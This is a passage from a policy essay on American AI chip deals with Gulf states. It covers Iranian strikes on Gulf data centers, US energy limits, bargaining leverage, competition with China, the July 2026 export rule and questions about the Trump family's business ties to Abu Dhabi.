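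That estimate is rough. It uses money as a stand-in for computing power, over a third of the investment had no identifiable operator, and the data end in 2024, before the Gulf deals. Richardson and colleagues also stress that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. Washington can order Microsoft to turn away a customer in Abu Dhabi, which helps against misuse, but it can't order an Emirati utility to keep supplying electricity. Having American companies operate Gulf data centers also does little to make them easier to replace. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 leads the group building the campus, so American companies there would depend on an Emirati developer for the site as well as on the Emirati state for power.

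### The Iranian strikes

The damage so far has come from Iran, and the host governments have seized nothing. On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran fired missiles at states across the Gulf. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

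*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the three sites went offline, disrupting banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain site because it supported enemy military and intelligence work. That claim is hard to reconcile with damage from falling debris. But the American military does run some of its work on Amazon's cloud. Nobody has said publicly whether the strikes interrupted any of it.

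Georgia Tech cites a *Financial Times* report that another drone struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1, and notes that Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai the next day. On July 21, Iran fired a missile at Amazon's Bahrain data center. In *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Goldman describes satellite images of extensive damage there. Amazon declined to comment to him, but its service dashboard still showed a disruption in the region months after the first attack.

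The long outage is good evidence that a damaged data center can take months to restore, but much weaker evidence of American dependence, because the customers known to have lost service were mostly in the Gulf. Cloud companies keep backup data and spare capacity elsewhere, so many customers can switch to another site. A developer using hundreds of thousands of chips to train one model would find switching harder, since few companies leave a second cluster of that size idle. Iran has not yet hit a working data center of that kind in the Gulf.

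Winter-Levy told the *Financial Times* that an attacker could take a data center offline by destroying some of its chillers, the machines that cool it. He called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and expected similar attacks outside the Middle East. If he is right, American and European data centers will need better protection too, though cheap Iranian drones can reach Abu Dhabi much more easily than they can reach Texas.

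Winter-Levy's earlier writing on the Gulf deals concentrated on other dangers. The 2024 study discusses espionage and seizure, and the two articles of May 2025 discuss China, surveillance and the loss of an American industry. None of them mentions missiles or drones. Before the war, however, he and Chris Chivvis did warn in the *Washington Post* that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical data centers, as Marks recalls in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*. In 2019, drones and cruise missiles had already knocked out 5.7 million barrels a day of Saudi oil production in one morning. Marks notes that Aramco recovered by drawing on spare capacity and reserves.

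Soliman replied in May 2026 that the strikes, which he thinks Iran meant to frighten investors, had failed. He argues that the Gulf still has state capital that can wait for returns, cheap energy and a good location. A signal's round trip between the Gulf and users in South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. The asset manager Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar would go ahead. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, also found that the richest Gulf states were continuing with their plans.

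Soliman has been largely right about investment so far, but dependence is a separate question. Iran did not have to scare off investors to show that it could interrupt the service for months. Soliman also cites figures that Iran fired 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones up to May 6, and that about 95 percent of them failed to hit anything. The rest still made 403 impacts. That rate is also an average across every target in the region, so it is a poor guide to the odds for one enormous campus that Iran has singled out. Soliman accepts part of this, since he recommends spreading sites out, adding backup power and cooling, and possibly giving large clusters their own air defenses.

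The war has also made the Gulf more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance there rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. In their financial model, a short war that delays construction by six months turns the UAE's small lead over the United States into a deficit of about 1.7 percent. A long war that delays construction by a year leaves the UAE 7.8 percent behind and sixth of the ten countries they studied. They call these results highly uncertain.

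By September 2026, the war had prompted UAE officials to rethink how and where to build the 5-gigawatt project, six unnamed people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, says a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus. That would make it harder for Iran to destroy everything at once, but it could also make it harder to use all the chips to train one model.

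Iran has kept up its threats. In October, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet PressTV, warned that further American attacks could put data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk. On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reports that he promised the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if Washington ordered new strikes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* adds that he was referring to sites still under construction. Destroying them would cost investors a lot of money, but American companies can't yet depend on data centers that aren't operating. Rezaei's threat will become more credible as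 the sites open.

### Whether the United States could build elsewhere

In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called worries about American energy "overblown." They argued that much of the problem was regulatory, so companies would find ways to build at home if officials sped up permits. If that failed, they said, companies could build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. Soliman, however, expected the energy shortage to last.

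A year later, the Carnegie researchers had moved somewhat closer to his position. In their June 2026 paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the United States "cannot build the AI future alone." Faster permits would not shorten the wait for transformers or gas turbines. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for large transformers, which the grid needs to change voltages, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, says it has sold out through 2028.

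Still, regulation strongly affects how quickly data centers can get power. OpenAI got its initial permit for gas turbines at Abilene within two weeks of applying. The Texas grid connects new power projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country, partly because it lets them start before every upgrade to the power lines is complete. Other states could copy these practices without waiting for new equipment.

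Local opposition may be harder to overcome. By June 2026, legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma had proposed bills to block new data centers, and in November Cook reported that protests had spread across the country. SpaceX's Arizona project faces both kinds of obstacle. County officials are due to vote on it on December 9, but the state's attorney general has asked them to wait. Voltgrid News also reports that SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades and may need gas turbines until the grid can supply enough power. The 2025 article's view that regulators could largely solve the problem now looks too optimistic, because residents who object to a data center may object even more if its permit is sped up.

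Allies could host some of the data centers that the United States can't. The Carnegie model compares the value of a single 100-megawatt data center in different countries, and a one-year delay in the United States would put it behind Finland and Canada as well as the UAE and India. But this doesn't show that Finland could host several gigawatts. Many allies also have very little AI compute now. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and Australia had no large AI cluster publicly known to be running when the paper came out. Allies could host much more by the early 2030s but probably not by 2027.

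The Gulf's electricity supply is also limited, so the region could add usefully to American data center capacity but could not replace it. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the Abu Dhabi project at full size could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

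A shortage of electricity in the United States gives companies a better reason to build in Abu Dhabi, but it also means they would need longer to replace any capacity they lost there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would address this by spreading more data centers across allied democracies. A limit on the share of its computing capacity that a company can place in any one country, like the old 7 percent rule, would serve the same purpose, but it would sometimes force companies to turn down the site where they could get electricity soonest.

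## Who gains leverage over whom

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. One argument is that Washington has it, because the Gulf states want American chips and can't get enough advanced ones elsewhere. The opposing argument is that Gulf rulers will have it once American companies rely on electricity, land and permits in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Both arguments can be right, because bargaining power shifts toward the Gulf states as the data centers are built.

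### Before and after construction

In May 2025, Gulf companies had money and building sites but few advanced chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the United States probably had more leverage then than it would have for years. American officials used some of it in the months after Trump announced the deals. Middle East Eye, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the officials were delaying the UAE's chips while they considered new terms and debated whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon.

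Once the chips arrive, Washington's main threat is to refuse replacements. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call this the government's strongest tool for making a partner keep its promises, because AI chips last only three to five years. But it works slowly. If the UAE received 500,000 chips a year and each lasted four years, it would eventually have 2 million. If Washington then stopped all shipments, a million would still be running two years later.

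A cutoff would start to hurt the buyer before the chips wore out, though, because competitors would be buying better ones. The Middle East Institute (2026) points out that advanced chips have only a short period of peak performance before the next generation arrives. It argues for faster approvals because delays reduce the buyer's return, but that loss also makes an American threat to delay more powerful.

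A host government could act much faster by cutting off a data center's electricity. But that would probably end the country's supply of new chips and frighten other investors, so quieter pressure is more likely. Officials could hold up a permit or raise the price of power, then ask for help with something unrelated. American companies with billions of dollars invested in the country would have a reason to take the host's side in Washington.

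Some Gulf projects already mix the two countries' interests in this way. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts, about 60 percent, are for an unnamed American customer, which would lose that capacity if Washington refused to supply the project. But the project is less than 2 percent of the size of what G42 and its partners plan for Abu Dhabi, so it would give Humain little leverage.

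### What Washington could have asked for

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors among their top suggestions. They also suggested asking for military, diplomatic and trade concessions, but acknowledged that tying too many unrelated issues to one negotiation has drawbacks. The table compares their suggestions with what the UAE is publicly known to have done by late 2026.

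| Possible concession | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors | No new government commitment; G42 announced its own divestment before the 2025 deal |
| Verified cancellation of any suspected Chinese military facilities in the UAE | No known commitment |
| An end to joint military exercises with China | No known commitment |
| Less Huawei equipment in 5G networks | No known commitment; G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its data centers |
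| Better access for the American military | Emirati support in the Iran war, with no published terms linking it to chips |
| Support at the United Nations, limits on aid to armed proxies, and lower trade barriers | No known commitment |

The UAE appears to have made few public commitments, though it may have made private ones. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found no visible concession on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. They do mention that Emirati officials have reportedly promised to make G42 an American company with mostly American owners. This could matter a great deal because it would give Washington more oversight of G42. But G42 got its temporary license-free access to chips before the promise was kept.

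The easiest concession to count is the investment that the UAE announced in the United States, which the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts at $1.4 trillion. That is nearly as much as the $1.5 trillion that Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly oversees, so it seems unlikely that all of it is new money available for American projects. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already expected such pledges to shrink under scrutiny. In July 2026 BIS nevertheless described the UAE as a source of over $1 trillion in foreign direct investment, while Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) describes a sum of that size as a pledge.

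Winter-Levy wrote in his 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment that negotiators could misjudge how badly a country wants chips. If they underestimate the demand, they give away a strategic technology for minor concessions. If they overestimate it, they lose the deal, and perhaps the market, to China. Slow negotiations can also harm the United States. Emirati sources told him that Chinese officials had used the delays over Microsoft's G42 deal to portray the United States as arrogant and unreliable. He also predicted that Trump might not bargain very hard because of his strong personal relationships with many Gulf leaders. The public terms so far fit that prediction better than his worry that negotiators would ask for too much.

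### Would refusal push the Gulf toward China?

The advocates' best argument is that if the United States refused, the Gulf would use Chinese AI instead, and Chinese companies could then use Gulf money and connections to sell the same systems elsewhere. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser, put this argument in positive terms in May 2025, when he said the partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region," according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025).

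There is some evidence that US export controls gave China an opening in the Gulf. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says that the 2023 export license requirement stalled major Gulf projects, and that Chinese companies then offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Gulf policymakers preferred American technology but had often turned to Chinese companies because Washington hesitated to work with Gulf states. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that broad export controls gave China influence over AI in the Middle East.

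Gulf companies responded to the restrictions in different ways. G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers within weeks of the 2023 requirement because it wanted American chips, while Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm joined a funding round for the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024. A refusal with a clear route to approval seems to have brought G42 closer to the United States, but it is unclear what G42 would have done if Washington had refused permanently.

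China's ability to replace American suppliers also depends on what the Gulf wants to buy, and China still looks like a poor alternative for supplying a giant training cluster. Winter-Levy argued in 2024 that China was unlikely to export many advanced chips because it couldn't make enough for itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' low estimate of Chinese production in 2025 supports this argument. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) supports it indirectly, since Chinese companies would have little reason to buy American chips in November 2026 if they had plenty of equally good ones at home. But the approvals do not show how many chips China made that year. They could even weaken American leverage a little, because a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia leaves more Huawei chips for export.

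Winter-Levy thought China might soon compete well in ordinary cloud services, because answering users' questions can require fewer top-end chips than training a frontier model. Gulf governments already use Chinese providers. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that TAMM, a UAE government platform, runs on Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei's cloud business has been helping the Saudi government build a data platform. The article recommends making Gulf governments replace such services as a condition of getting chips. Selling the chips without that condition would not be enough, since a government can train models on Nvidia hardware and keep its public services on Tencent's cloud.

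Advocates also expect the deals to spread American technology well beyond the Gulf. The Middle East Institute hopes that countries in East Africa and South Asia will copy the arrangement and connect to American systems. Lawfare points to Microsoft and G42's investment in Kenya, where Gulf money helps Microsoft enter a market in which it might not have built alone. Such funding could be valuable because China's government spends more than the US government on AI infrastructure abroad.

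Whether Gulf data centers give Washington influence depends on who runs the systems. Georgetown University's research center CSET warns that without lasting American leverage, the partnerships could be American-led in name only. An African ministry that rents Nvidia chips from G42 would probably call Abu Dhabi when it needed something. Gulf investors are also keeping other options open. Leber and colleagues note that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has invested in a data center near Paris with the French developer Mistral, and Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing company.

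The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University calls the administration's approach high-risk and says it is unclear whether it is better than Biden's. The case for selling chips is good where a Chinese company could realistically win the contract, but much weaker for hundreds of thousands of frontier chips a year, which China could not supply.

### What Gulf governments could do with the chips

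Even if the chips never reach China, an autocratic government could use them itself. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. AI makes surveillance cheaper because models can do the work of thousands of analysts reading messages and transcribing calls. A government could also use models to look for weaknesses in other people's software to exploit in cyber operations. If it ran an openly published model on its own chips, no outside company would be able to notice.

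One objection is that governments don't need cutting-edge chips to repress people. The Carnegie study mentions that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information, long before today's AI models existed. Facial recognition also runs on modest hardware, and a government can rent computing power abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy partly agree. They think blocking sales of tens of thousands of chips is impractical, even though that many would be enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis or nuclear weapons modeling. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer runs nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips, not many more than the 35,000 newer Nvidia chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025.

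A limit designed to keep frontier AI in the United States would do little to protect dissidents in the Gulf. Who owns the chips still matters, because an American cloud company can refuse a customer or close an account. Microsoft's agreement with G42, for example, reportedly bans surveillance. But a UAE ministry that buys its own chips under the July 2026 rule doesn't need a cloud company's permission to use them.

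Military AI depends on people as well as chips. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* reports that an Emirati general tried to hire technologists who were leaving the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service in 2025. He did so openly, contacting an American defense liaison office first. The attempt suggests that the UAE wants military AI but lacks some of the experts to build it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy similarly argue that many countries would struggle to train frontier models even with enough chips.

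The chips could also reduce Israel's technological advantage over its neighbors. American law requires the government to consider that advantage when it approves arms sales in the region, but the requirement does not cover commercial AI chips. Semafor reports that the UAE now has an export status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has. Israel has far more experience in building military AI, so the new status does not put the UAE ahead in that field. Similar access for Saudi Arabia would probably worry Israeli planners more, because the UAE has had diplomatic relations with Israel since 2020, while Saudi Arabia had none when Trump announced the deals.

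### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed many of the remaining restrictions on exports to the UAE. Approved companies can now receive chips without individual licenses, and the Emirati government can receive some military equipment, satellites and civil nuclear technology without them. G42's exemption covers only advanced computing. The rule also sets out how other companies operating in the UAE can request approval and gives the commerce secretary 30 days to decide.

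BIS expects to receive only about 50 fewer license applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and each gave American officials an opportunity to set conditions. Leber and colleagues worried that Washington had also given up the limits it had imposed through licenses on Chinese customers' remote use of UAE data centers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (AP, 2026) describes November restrictions that fill part of that gap. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, which benefits from the change, rejected some of the criticism as inaccurate. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that he expects the change to improve security.

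One reading is that Washington was rewarding the UAE for its help. In the Federal Register, BIS wrote that the UAE had played a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* also presents the chips as a reward. Freifeld reported that the UAE was also becoming more important to American strategy toward Iran. Generosity in July might therefore have encouraged later cooperation.

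The UAE had already given the help, which weakens this reading. It also had its own reasons to oppose Iran, which was firing missiles at it. Nobody has shown that the Emiratis would have done less without the chips. The war can't explain the original policy, since Trump had promised the UAE large numbers of chips in May 2025, but it better explains why BIS dropped the license requirement in mid-2026.

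The other reading is that Gulf influence contributed to the change. Semafor reports that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for it for years. A month before the first deal, Adamson (2025) warned the administration about the growing Emirati campaign for chips in *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy*, and Sheikh Tahnoon had visited the White House that March. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports, citing three former officials and two other people, that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department. Overruling staff does not prove improper influence, because elected leaders can reasonably give an ally's help in a war more weight than an export specialist would.

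The two readings overlap, since helping in a war is a good way to gain influence. Neither supports the prediction that hosting American AI would give Gulf rulers leverage. Most of the Abu Dhabi campus was unbuilt in July, so the UAE hosted little American computing capacity that it could threaten. The UAE won the change with military help, money and access to the president. Once the campus is running, the UAE will be able to use that in bargaining too.

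Washington could regain its leverage if BIS restored the license requirement. Leber and colleagues think the UAE's new status may be vulnerable if relations sour or power changes hands in Washington. But taking away access from a wartime partner would be a bigger diplomatic step than refusing another license application.

### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

The president's family had financial ties to people who benefited from the rule. Bruggeman and Brennan (2026), in *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*, report that a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million in January 2025 for a stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and a fierce critic of the rule, says in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls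 on AI Chips* (2026) that Trump personally made $263 million from the deal.

MGX has a separate connection to World Liberty. It paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a World Liberty digital currency meant to be worth a dollar, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Issuers of such currencies usually back them with dollars or government debt and keep the interest, so at 4 percent, $2 billion in reserves would earn $80 million a year. In the July rule, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX.

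The administration says there is no conflict of interest because Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. Such a trust keeps him out of daily business decisions, but he can still know that an Emirati investor has paid his family's company, and he still has an interest in the company's success.

The timing is suspicious, but there are other plausible explanations. Trump's advisers wanted to sell American AI widely, Winter-Levy had already expected a soft bargain with the Gulf before the World Liberty purchase, and the UAE later helped in a war. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain through general policy, because it favors a named company that had done business with the president's family. But MGX is also one of Abu Dhabi's main AI investors, so officials might have singled it out anyway.

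Members of Congress have asked for records that could help settle this. In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren requested any security analysis the Commerce Department did before changing the UAE's status. A House letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove asks whether the president or his staff requested the change and whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense approved it. Under Secretary Kessler, who runs BIS, had testified that he took no part in conversations with World Liberty or the Trump family about export policy toward the UAE, but his denial does not cover what other officials discussed.
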